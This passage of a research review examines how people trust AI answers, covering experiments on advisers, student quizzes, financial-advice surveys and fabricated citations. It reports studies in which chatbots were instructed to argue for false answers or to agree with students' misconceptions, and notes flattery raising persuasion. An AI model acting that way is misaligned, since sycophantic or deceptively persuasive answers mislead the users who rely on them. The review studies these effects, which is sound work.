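| 1: one the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: the right answer the person was surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: the right answer the person was surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |

In the third experiment, 420 students answered the fifth question correctly and were on average 95% sure of their answer. The adviser then argued for the false answer. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each earlier question, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% to give up their correct answer, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Among students who had received no feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded 38% and the always-wrong one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

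The 67% figure matters as much as the 48% figure. These people had good evidence that their adviser was reliable, and that evidence made them easier to mislead when the adviser later argued for something false. Feedback protects people from a tool that is always wrong, but it can make the rare errors of a usually reliable tool more convincing.

Feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure of their own answers either. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded 61% of them after four corrections in a row, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. This again shows the gap between trust and reliance, since people with no firm view of their own may follow an adviser they distrust.

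Without feedback, participants could tell a good adviser from a bad one only by judging its arguments, because the researchers had arranged for every adviser to agree with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagree on the other two. People could do this to some extent. On the early questions of the third experiment, without feedback, they sided with the adviser in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had resisted its false arguments didn't go on to treat the adviser as unreliable.

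Participants' initial confidence made a large difference. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that AI advisers arguing for the truth had almost no advantage over those arguing for a falsehood when participants were 50% sure of the opposite answer. When participants were 90% sure of it, the advantage was about 17 percentage points. This is a problem for people who consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Self-reported expertise in the subject gave no protection, though people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

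Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first two experiments fit this, because people without feedback followed every adviser about as often as people with feedback followed the always-right one. The third fits less well, because the always-right adviser persuaded 67% of people who knew its record and only 38% of those who didn't. This suggests that a good record can also add trust when people start out sure of themselves.

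These percentages do not estimate how often savers or pupils believe false answers. The wrong advisers were instructed to argue for false answers, whereas a chatbot that hallucinates in ordinary use has no such instruction and may back down when the user objects. The questions were hard puzzles, on which people scored about 49% at first, no better than guessing. Participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations with the adviser. The difference between feedback and no feedback is better supported, because the third experiment assigned people to the two conditions at random.

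### Is it because the adviser is an AI?

In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant, and everyone received feedback. Over all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% for an AI that had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference too small to show that a perfect record helped them.

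Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but the AI may equally have been better at arguing. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was human, although 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. The human advisers were ordinary people defending assigned answers on subjects they often knew little about, so an expert such as a physics teacher would have been a fairer comparison. The AI's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics. Even when defending a true answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

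People do not seem to believe an answer just because it is labeled "AI". Li and Aral showed people identical text as either an AI answer or an ordinary search result. On average, people trusted the text slightly less, and were less willing to share it, when it was presented as an AI answer. The drop in trust did not hold up in one of the statistical checks, but Li and Aral found no sign that people deferred more to AI.

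### Agreement with what the user already thinks

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates repair two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on the same model and received the same notes on what the student had misunderstood. The researchers told one chatbot to go along with the student's ideas. The other had no special instruction and usually corrected the student's mistakes.

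Students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot, but only 4.8% with the agreeable one, which was not statistically different from zero. They brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and followed the advice about equally often, but they spent much more of their time on unproductive advice with the agreeable one. Quizzes before and after each task showed that mistaken beliefs weakened with the corrective chatbot but not with the agreeable one.

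Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other, and they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Several who saw some difference attributed it to how they had asked their questions. One student rejected a correct warning from the corrective chatbot and then rated that chatbot unreliable because it had disagreed.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study had 24 people and the results varied widely. The researchers also made the agreeable chatbot more agreeable than usual, and gave it something to agree with by asking students to write down their theories first. Still, the same mechanism would work in Daniel's case. If he asks a chatbot to confirm that the mill owners gave in, an agreeable one will wrongly say they did, and he is least likely to question an error that matches what he already believes.

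Praise may also make a false answer more persuasive. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the odds of persuading a participant were about 2.5 times as high when GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 flattered them in its first message. The experiments did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the link. Flattery is not necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive despite using it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

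### When checking pays

Believing an answer without checking it may be quite sensible, rather than a human failing, when the tool is nearly always right. Theta was right half the time and some of Jones and colleagues' advisers were never right, but current models answer many everyday questions correctly. Participants bring expectations from those models into the laboratory, where they also lose nothing by being wrong.

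Whether checking is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, $d$ the chance that a check would find an error if there is one, $L$ the cost of acting on an error, and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking pays when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L > c .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maria's chatbot is right 95% of the time, that checking the handbook would reveal four out of five errors, and that she values the ten minutes this takes at £3. Checking is worthwhile if an error would cost her more than $3/(0.05 \times 0.8)$, or £75. If she earns £30,000 and the chatbot tells her that her employer matches contributions up to 3% of salary when the true figure is 5%, she could miss £600 a year in employer contributions. The check is then worth £24 to her on average, eight times the value of her time. She could reasonably skip it only if the chatbot were right more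 than 99.4% of the time. If a mistake would cost her £20, the same check is worth only 80p, so she should accept the answer without checking.

So at this level of accuracy, the objection holds only for cheap mistakes. It also assumes that Maria knows how accurate the tool is. If she thinks it is right 99% of the time, she will check only when an error would cost more than £375, even though checking is worthwhile above £75. Her reasoning is sound, but she overestimates the tool's accuracy and, without feedback, has little chance of correcting that estimate.

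Maria would save a great deal of work if she could tell which answers were doubtful. Suppose something in the chatbot's answers let her pick out 20 in every 100 as suspicious, and those 20 contained four of the five errors. One suspicious answer in five would be wrong, so checking it would be worthwhile whenever a mistake cost more than about £19. For the other 80 answers, a mistake would have to cost more than £300. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment had no signal nearly that good, so someone in Maria's position has to decide by the stakes alone.

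In the experiments, people who opened one of Theta's sources spent about a minute longer on the question, and when Theta was wrong, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to get the right answer. If a tool were wrong only 5% of the time and checking helped just as much, opening a source for each of 100 answers would take about 103 extra minutes and correct about 0.64 errors. That is roughly two hours and 40 minutes per corrected error, and few people would spend that long on trivia.

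Effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because moving a mouse over a citation takes about a second, and Ding and colleagues' participants did it for fewer than one answer in ten. Low stakes don't fully explain it either, since even with a small bonus on offer, the learners in Li and colleagues' statistics experiment did not report most of the errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom stop to judge whether a helpful speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them. In a six-person pilot, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found that opening an answer with "I'm not sure" raised the rate of source-checking from 30% to 70%. The sample is far too small to rely on, but the result fits the idea that people need a reason to check as well as an easy way to do it.

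Maria's calculation also includes only her own losses. If a mistake would cost her £50, which is below her £75 threshold, she sensibly doesn't check. But if she then repeats the answer to four colleagues who act on it, the same mistake would cost the five of them £250. Checking the handbook would have taken £3 of her time and been worth £10 to the group.

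## Trust in practice: savers, investors, students and teachers

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people grew warier of a bad adviser only if they learned the right answer after each question. Students often get this kind of feedback, but savers seldom do.

Daniel's teacher will mark his essay within a week or two, and if she knows about the strike, she will correct his account of how it ended. Quizzes and mathematics exercises come with an answer key. Maria's question also has a definite answer in her scheme's handbook, and her first pension statement would reveal the mistake if she knew what to look for. Other savers may not discover a mistake for years, if ever. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* describes a hypothetical woman called Suzy who asks a chatbot about retirement. The answer may ignore that her husband is younger and in poor health, which affects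 when she should claim her state pension. It may also suggest converting her savings plan in a way that raises her health insurance premiums two years later.

With investments, even the outcome is a poor guide. Bad advice can make money in a rising market, and good advice can lose it.

Savers and students also lack different kinds of knowledge. Daniel knows little about the strike, but he has a textbook, class notes and classmates working on the same topic. Maria knows her own salary and debts, but probably not the rules that apply to them. Her provider may correct its tool's answer for everyone after another member complains, but if she asks a general chatbot, nobody who knows her scheme is likely to see the answer.

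### Who asks chatbots about money

Estimates of how many people ask AI about money vary widely. Gallup polled 5,075 US adults in March and April 2026, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help, But Few Trust It* (2026). Its partner was Edward Jones, a financial advice firm with an interest in how people compare advisers with chatbots. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that 18% of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. About three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so roughly one adult in seven had used AI tools for it.

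Other companies report higher figures. The data company J.D. Power surveyed 4,000 people and found that 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months, according to WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*. That question covers more than advice about pensions or shares. Some users had asked how to make their money go further and were told to buy cheaper cereal. In Credit One Bank's survey, *51% of U.S. Consumers Expect AI to Replace Financial Advisors* (2026), 26% had sought financial advice from AI in the past year. J.D. Power's earlier figure of 51% (2025) is doubtful because the question printed with it was only about whether people use AI tools to find information or answer questions.

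Kemp describes a gap between use and confidence. No more than 30% of US adults have at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, and only 3% have a great deal, while 79% have at least some confidence in human advisers. But more adults have some confidence in AI than have used it for guidance, so these totals don't show that anyone is following a source they distrust. Gallup would have to report users' confidence separately to show that.

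People seem readier to trust chatbots on other subjects. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots' accuracy at least somewhat on each of five subjects, including health and law. The survey did not cover money or schoolwork. These figures are probably too high for the general public, because 93% of the online sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos poll they cite.

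Trust also depends on the kind of financial question. *Financial Professional or Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2024 report from the foundation of US brokerage regulator FINRA, found that 37% of people trusted information about dividing up a portfolio when it came from a professional and 30% when it came from AI. On savings and debt, people generally trusted information from either source, but among Black respondents, 69% trusted the professional and 48% the AI.

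### Losses that people report

The most alarming figure on harm comes from a survey of 2,000 Americans that Pearl.com paid the polling firm Censuswide to run (FA Magazine, 2025). Pearl.com sells AI answers checked by human experts, so it gains if people distrust unchecked ones. The survey found that 20% had acted on financial advice from AI, and 19% had lost $100 or more by following it (Ohio Society of CPAs, *Poll*, 2025).

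If both percentages describe the same people and period, about 95% of those who acted on the advice lost money, which is hard to believe. The questions probably differed in some way that the published figures don't show. FA Magazine reports that 22% had followed AI's advice on buying stocks, which is more than the 20% who had supposedly acted on any financial advice.

A Pearl spokesperson said respondents decided for themselves what counted as bad advice, and the poll did not ask how they had lost the money. Someone whose shares fell could have reported a loss even if every statement in the advice was true.

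Other surveys give very different impressions. In *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), by the UK price comparison service Uswitch, 23% of AI users said wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem. A quarter of this group, or about 6% of AI users, reported a financial loss. *Using AI for Personal Finances* reports a US poll commissioned by the personal finance site NerdWallet, in which 29% of the users asked said a chatbot had hurt their finances and 39% said it had helped. According to The Decision Magazine's *Chatbots Become the New Financial Advisors*, a survey by the finance app Credit Karma found that about 80% of those who had asked AI about money thought it had improved their situation.

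Surveys also miss losses that people never discover. More than half of the failures in Saturn's test were omissions, and a saver who misses a deadline because the chatbot left it out has no reason to report a loss.

### Liking an adviser and getting good advice

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) compared what people thought of an AI adviser with how good its advice was. They recruited 64 people interested in investing and analysed results from 60. Each participant read a description of an imaginary investor and played that role. A chatbot built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies' shares, one at a time. The participant then ranked the four shares.

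A financial expert had already ranked the same shares by how well they suited that investor. If $d$ is the difference between the participant's rank and the expert's rank for a share, and there are no ties, the score for agreement is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10} .$$

The score is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, and random rankings average 0. Swapping two neighbouring shares costs 0.2.

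Participants averaged 0.11 with a chatbot that had no information about the investor and 0.31 with one that used the preferences it had collected. With the second chatbot, the average was 0.48 when it had recorded most of the preferences correctly. When it had not, the average was −0.23, so the chatbot steered people towards unsuitable shares. Some of these failures occurred because participants confused financial terms, and others because the chatbot hallucinated preferences.

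Participants barely noticed the difference in quality. They rated both chatbots 5.69 out of 7 for knowledge of the shares, and the only clear difference in their ratings was that they thought the personalised one gave them more of the information they needed.

A second group compared two personalised chatbots, one extroverted and one conscientious. Participants scored 0.12 with the extroverted chatbot and 0.26 with the conscientious one, but they were more willing to use the extroverted one to help them choose shares (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7). They were also more content to rely on it, though this difference was clear only among people whose preferences both chatbots had captured. According to the paper's abstract, users were also more satisfied with the extroverted chatbot, but that difference (5.58 against 5.27) was not statistically significant.

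It is also uncertain whether the extroverted chatbot gave worse advice, because about 30 people ranked only four shares each and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.14. The comparison between the personalised and unpersonalised chatbots is stronger evidence that people can't judge the advice. When the chatbot had understood the investor, the quality of the advice clearly differed, but the ratings were still similar.

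People may have preferred the extroverted chatbot because of its wording. It used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. The conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words, and some participants found it less confident. But the participants were all choosing for an imaginary person, and might have been more careful with their own money.

### Advice that sounds professional

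In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the writing style of financial advice separately from its source label. They prepared advice on eight decisions, including housing, credit card debt and travel insurance. Each piece had three versions, in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, with the same facts, figures and recommendation. The 285 US adults in the experiment saw the correct source label, a wrong one or none, and gave 1,140 ratings in total.

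Using the planner's style instead of the AI style raised ratings of the advice's clarity, reasoning and relevance by 0.33 standard deviations and lowered concern that it was misleading or financially harmful by 0.25. An expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable, by 0.23 standard deviations, and slightly improved ratings of the message, but it did not clearly reduce concern about harm. An AI label had no clear effect on any of these judgments.

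When participants later saw all three styles side by side, 47% ranked the planner's first and 24% the AI's. Only 7% said the displayed source had influenced their choice, although people do not always accurately report what influenced them.

These effects are modest. Style, label, the type of decision and the participant's familiarity with it together explained about 11% of the variation in trust. Independent readers also found extra information that might matter in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions, so the content was not perfectly constant.

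The experiment by Kapadia and colleagues shows that a professional style can make the same recommendation seem safer. A language model can imitate that style even if no qualified planner has seen the answer. The experiment included no planted errors, so it can't show whether people notice false advice.

### Correcting a false belief or strengthening it

Sometimes the user already holds a false belief, such as that last year's best fund will do best again. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that tested the effects of discussing such beliefs with a chatbot.

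Participants first rated their agreement with ten statements about finance, from −100 to 100, without knowing that all ten were common misconceptions. In the first experiment, they then talked to GPT-4o about the one they believed most strongly. The researchers had given the model finance professors' reasoning on the subject and told it to correct the belief. Agreement fell about 30 points more than it did for a neutral statement that people discussed in the same way. The drop remained ten days later among those who returned. On average, people ended up near zero, so they had become unsure of the misconception without firmly rejecting it.

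The second experiment, with 721 people in the analysis, compared four activities. A chatbot instructed to correct the misconception reduced agreement with it by about 49 points more than an unrelated task did. A chatbot instructed only to discuss it made no difference on average, but 27.6% of the people who used that chatbot moved at least five points further towards the misconception. The figure was 10.8% after the unrelated task and about 20% among people who wrote down their reasons for believing the misconception.

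GPT-4o's own inconsistency may explain this. When the researchers asked it about the same statements five times each, its answers on average agreed with several of the misconceptions, and sometimes switched between agreement and disagreement. A user could easily have received an answer that supported the error. A newer model might be more consistent.

The two chatbots differed in format as well as instructions. Only the correcting one held a conversation of several turns, which may account for some of its success. The researchers also excluded 24% of its users, some for sending too few relevant messages, but only 1% of the discussion chatbot's users. If the people who wrote least were also the hardest to persuade, excluding them made the correction look more effective. These problems don't affect the comparison between the discussion chatbot and the unrelated task, where exclusions were rare.

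In the first experiment, people who knew less about finance found the chatbot more credible and changed their minds more. This is useful when the chatbot is right, but Jones and colleagues' advisers also persuaded people of falsehoods in conversation, so people who know less about finance may also be the easiest to mislead. Simplifying the explanation does not always help. In the third experiment, arguments pitched well below a person's self-rated knowledge reduced agreement by 29 points less than arguments at the right level did.

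All three experiments measured stated beliefs, so they don't show whether anyone invested differently afterwards. Ross and colleagues still warn that a financial "wellness" chatbot designed only to engage its users could strengthen the misconceptions it is supposed to address.

### Correct help that students could not use

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied how university students used ChatGPT-4 during short quizzes in autumn 2023. ChatGPT replaced the students' usual peer tutors for the first half-hour of some sessions. The quizzes covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health, and teaching assistants marked the answers. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to classify each of 315 conversations with 182 students by whether ChatGPT's help was correct and relevant and whether the student followed it.

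| ChatGPT's help | Followed, answer right | Followed, answer wrong | Not followed, answer right | Not followed, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Even correct and relevant help did students little good. Those who followed it answered correctly 50% of the time, compared with 43% for those who didn't. In one conversation, a student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and ChatGPT gave it correctly. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, presumably forgetting to convert the temperature from Celsius to kelvin.

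In the study by Zheng and colleagues, students followed ChatGPT's help in 30 of the 56 conversations where it was wrong. That rate, 54%, is not far below the 62% for correct and relevant help, so students were only slightly better than chance at deciding which help to use. Zheng and colleagues see a sign of critical thinking in the fact that students followed wrong help and failed in only 13 conversations, about 4%, but that is a share of all conversations, and ChatGPT was not wrong in most of them.

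Of the 30 who followed wrong help, 17 still got the right answer. Some of ChatGPT's errors may have been minor, and GPT-4o may have labelled some correct help as wrong. Its labels matched human ones in just over 85% of test cases, so the mislabelled conversations could be nearly as numerous as those in which ChatGPT was wrong. The figures for wrong help are therefore much less reliable than those for correct help.

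Nearly half of the students used ChatGPT for only one question. Most were new to it in 2023, and today's students have had much more practice. But practice may not improve their judgment, since frequent AI users did worse among Deutsch and Oca's engineering students. Those who felt most able to spot hallucinations also did worse, though this second link could be due to chance. Most students were highly confident in their judgments, whether right or wrong.

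### How students say they spot hallucinations

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students what hallucinations they had encountered and how they recognised them. Wrong or non-existent sources made up nearly a quarter of the problems they described. Other students had received a scientist's biography with invented details, or code for a small electronic device. The code looked right but failed when they ran it.

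Of 96 useful comments about detecting errors, 54% described judging the answer by how it looked. Students became suspicious when an answer seemed illogical, too long, too general or inconsistent. These signs help students catch clumsy errors but not a plausible wrong date.

The other 46% described verifying answers in some way. About 70% of these comments mentioned an outside check, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code. The remaining 30% mentioned repeating the question to the same model, asking it for a source or asking how confident it was. Repeating a question can expose a guess that changes each time, but not an error the model repeats, like GPT-5.1's in Deutsch and Oca's mechanics test.

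Some students also thought the model looks up answers in a database and makes something up when it finds nothing. A student who believes this may trust any answer that sounds as if it came from a record.

Students can describe only the hallucinations they noticed, so these accounts can't show how many they missed. Computer engineers also have an unusually good way to catch errors, because faulty code often fails at once, while Daniel has no similar test for a paragraph about a mill strike.

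### What teachers notice

Teachers should be better than their students at spotting false answers, because they know the subject and often have the solutions. None of the studies described here tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from the human tutors in the UK trial of LearnLM, but nobody rechecked the messages they approved, so the share of errors they caught is unknown.

Those tutors also had advantages that a teacher preparing a lesson may lack. Checking messages was their job, and each message concerned a single mathematics question. A history teacher who asks a chatbot for background on an unfamiliar strike is in much the same position as Daniel, except that her pupils have more reason to believe her. An experiment could measure how much familiarity with a topic helps teachers catch errors by planting mistakes in lesson materials, some on topics they know well and some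 on topics new to them.

### When rejecting a correct answer costs more

Skepticism leads to mistakes too. Deutsch and Oca's students rejected right solutions far more often than they accepted wrong ones, and on one electricity question 12 of the 38 rejected a correct solution. Deutsch and Oca write in one sentence that students were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, but their figures contradict this.

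With a fairly accurate tool, such students would make far more mistakes by rejecting right solutions than by accepting wrong ones. Suppose the tool gets 90 out of 100 solutions right. At the rates in that study, students would reject about 19 of the 90 right solutions and accept fewer than one of the 10 wrong ones. Accepting wrong solutions would do more harm overall only if each one did more than about 24 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

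Distrusting an AI tool's answers might help a strong student. If she rejects a right solution, she loses a few minutes working it out again, whereas believing a false idea could lose her marks in an exam. A weaker student may be unable to solve the problem alone, so rejecting correct help can leave him with nothing. In Zheng and colleagues' quizzes, students ignored correct and relevant help in 81 attempts, and 46 of those attempts ended in a wrong answer. But if the 81 attempts had succeeded as often as those that followed such help, there would have been only about five more right answers. Those students needed help with applying the advice more than encouragement to trust it.

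For beginners, the greater danger may be accepting false answers. Learners in Li and colleagues' statistics experiment reported few of the chatbot's errors.

Among savers, people with a simple question and nobody else to ask probably lose most by rejecting correct answers. Kemp reports that among Americans who sought guidance, 14% of those who were financially stressed had used a professional adviser, compared with 60% of those who felt financially secure and fulfilled. The stressed group was more likely to use AI, at 21% against 15%. AI advice may well be worth following for basic saving decisions. Taha Choukhmane of MIT and his colleagues had 1,000 adults write questions for an AI model, then simulated the lifetime effects of following its answers. WNYC reports that people would on the whole end up with more savings, but that the model's advice after a job loss included spending cuts the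 researchers thought too harsh and left out using emergency savings.

Believing a false answer of 3% would cost Maria £600 a year, as calculated earlier, but ignoring the correct answer of 5% could cost her the employer's whole contribution of £1,500. Reading the handbook would prevent either loss, but if she isn't going to read it, distrusting the chatbot may cost her more than trusting it.

An AI model's first answer can be wrong when the right one depends on many details of the user's situation. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told WNYC that she had asked an AI model how to structure her firm when her husband joined it. The model confidently recommended one type of company, then switched to another as she added more information. She knew enough to keep going, but a client without her training might have acted on the first answer and registered the wrong kind of company.

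## How a wrong answer travels from one user to others

If Danielle Harrison had accepted the model's first answer, she would have registered the wrong kind of company and paid for the mistake herself, but the error would not have spread to anyone else. Many false answers about money probably affect only the person who asked. Accountancy Age's *AI 'slop' in the books* (2026) reports a survey of 500 UK accountants and bookkeepers by Dext, which sells bookkeeping software. Half of the firms had seen clients lose money by relying on chatbots for tax and financial advice.

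That figure counts firms with at least one such client, so it could be true even if the losses were rare. Suppose every firm has 200 clients (an invented number), each with the same small chance $p$ of such a loss. Half of the firms will see at least one case when

$$1-(1-p)^{200} = 0.5 ,$$

which makes $p$ about 0.35%, or one client in 290. The survey does bear on the premise that nobody downstream catches the error. The accountants caught these errors, but only after the clients had lost money.

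An error can spread by four routes, reaching people who never asked the question or many people who asked it separately. Researchers have measured some parts of these routes, journalists have documented individual cases of others, and the rest is supported only by plausible argument.

| Route | Example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A professional or teacher passes the answer on as their own | Maria's adviser repeats an internal assistant's "8%" | Documented cases, and surveys of what finance staff believe has happened |
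| The answer enters a document that others cite | Daniel's invented book turns up in a published article about the strike | Measured, but only for references |
| Many people separately receive the same answer | The provider's tool tells 500 new employees "8%" | Measured in small tests of single models; effects on markets only argued |
| The falsehood returns through search results or training data | A pupil searches for the invented book and finds an entry for it | Measured for one search engine; only argued for training data |

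### Professionals who pass an answer on as their own

Macabacus surveyed users of its software for building and checking financial models, and 62% believed that an AI error at their firm had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year (Randall, 2026). This doesn't support the headline of Randall's article, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, because the survey asked individuals, several of whom may work for the same firm, and some of the errors may have reached only people inside the firm.

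Many of the 62% were also guessing, since 46% described their situation as "probably, but no one noticed". If the 46% is a share of the 62%, as Randall's wording implies, about a third of all respondents had firmer grounds for their belief. If it is a share of all respondents, only 16% did. The press release, Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), mentions the company's 75,000 users but not how many people replied. Macabacus sells tools for catching such errors, so it benefits if firms worry about them.

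In the same survey, 43% of junior staff said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of senior staff. Randall suggests that this gap makes errors more likely to go unnoticed. It could just as well help catch them, because senior staff review the work and those with doubts have a reason to look harder. About 85% of respondents spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated material before it goes to a client, though the survey doesn't show how many errors they find.

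A survey by Workiva, which sells software for company reporting, provides somewhat better evidence because it was about errors that somebody had found. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. The survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals and 367 institutional investors, according to Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards*. But a trivial slip in one board presentation would count as much as a false profit figure in an annual report.

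FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 47% of the investors surveyed said they actively look for AI errors in companies' disclosures. None of the sources cited here identifies a company filing that contained a hallucinated figure, so the only evidence about filings is what executives told a vendor.

Reports that consultants write for clients provide firmer cases. Deloitte, one of the largest accounting and consulting firms, wrote a $1.6 million plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province that was short of nurses and doctors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how the plan cited several studies that do not exist and attributed them to real researchers. A watchdog has since said that it cannot investigate Deloitte's use of AI (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate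 Deloitte over use of AI*). Internal emails also showed that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to the journalists who were investigating the report.

LeoDex's *KPMG* reports two similar cases, in which EY withdrew a cybersecurity report in May 2026 because AI had made up 16 of its 27 citations, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of a government contract over hallucinations in another report. The article is about a different firm's survey and mentions both cases only in passing, so it is weak evidence for the details.

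These cases concern health care and cybersecurity, but a pension fund that hires a consultant, like the province, pays for expertise and may not know that a model wrote part of the text. The cases came to light through references, which any reader can look up. A journalist would find it much harder to spot a false sentence with no reference, so known cases probably underrepresent such errors.

There is even less evidence about teachers. Editors of a higher education journal co-wrote an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references cite nonexistent articles or give the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Fake references can be a sign of AI use, but they don't prove it. None of the sources cited here documents a teacher who gave pupils a hallucinated fact, but that may be only because few people outside a school read its worksheets.

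### Counting references to works that do not exist

Four recent studies have counted fabricated references, which is possible because a cited work either exists or does not, and large databases list most published research. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*, which Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) summarises. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of subjects and included preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined research on the teaching of computing, and *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from conferences on AI and computer security.

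| Study | References covered | Fabricated or untraceable | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 in 2,810 papers | One paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, one in 277 in early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million, 2020 to 2025 | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone | Stable until late 2022, with the steepest rise from mid-2024 |
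| Denny and colleagues | 113,588, 2021 to April 2026 | 30 in 14 papers | From 3 to 17 at the main conference between 2025 and 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million, 2020 to 2025 | 603, plus 136 with wrong details | Papers with either problem rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025 |

Topaz and colleagues checked references using the identifying number that the PubMed database gives each paper it lists. If a reference's number belonged to a different paper, their software searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted the reference as fabricated if no database had the work, and as an ordinary error if one did. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) explains that the team used AI to set aside harmless discrepancies, such as informally shortened titles.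 They estimated how many of the flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they missed.

The audit may have missed many fabricated references. It left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, according to HealthDay (2026). An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could count it only if its reference carried another paper's number. Fabricated references are therefore probably more common among those the audit left out.

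Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide whether each reference was fabricated. They searched for every title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, and the team looked for the remainder in Google Scholar. Some titles still had no match. These included real but obscure works, and such failures had occurred at a steady rate before chatbots existed. The team attributed only the increase to hallucination. In simplified form, the number of hallucinated references in month $t$ is

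$$H_t = N_t\,(u_t - u_0),$$

where $N_t$ is the number of references, $u_t$ the share without a match and $u_0$ the share without a match before chatbots.

By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). It was 1.91%, or about one reference in 52, on SSRN, where researchers in the social sciences and law post working papers. SSRN also hosts much academic finance research, but the figure covers all its subjects. The total of 146,932 is an estimate, because the data stopped in August and the team assumed that the trend continued to December.

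The two largest studies disagree about how many references are fabricated in PubMed Central, the only archive they both cover. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of the checked references were fabricated. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for August is about 20 times higher. The missing PubMed numbers probably explain much of the gap. Another possible reason is that the subtraction counts as hallucination anything that made references harder to match after 2022, such as authors citing more very recent work that databases had not yet listed. Both studies show a steep rise from mid-2024, and that rise is better established than either total.

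Zhao and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound because it counts only titles that do not exist. Such a count would miss 17 of the 30 fabricated references in the computing education study, which attached false details to a real title, always including at least one made-up or wrong author. The other 13 were wholly invented. One of the 17 credited a real paper about AI-written code to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Someone who searched for that title online, as Daniel did with his book, would find the paper and assume the reference was sound.

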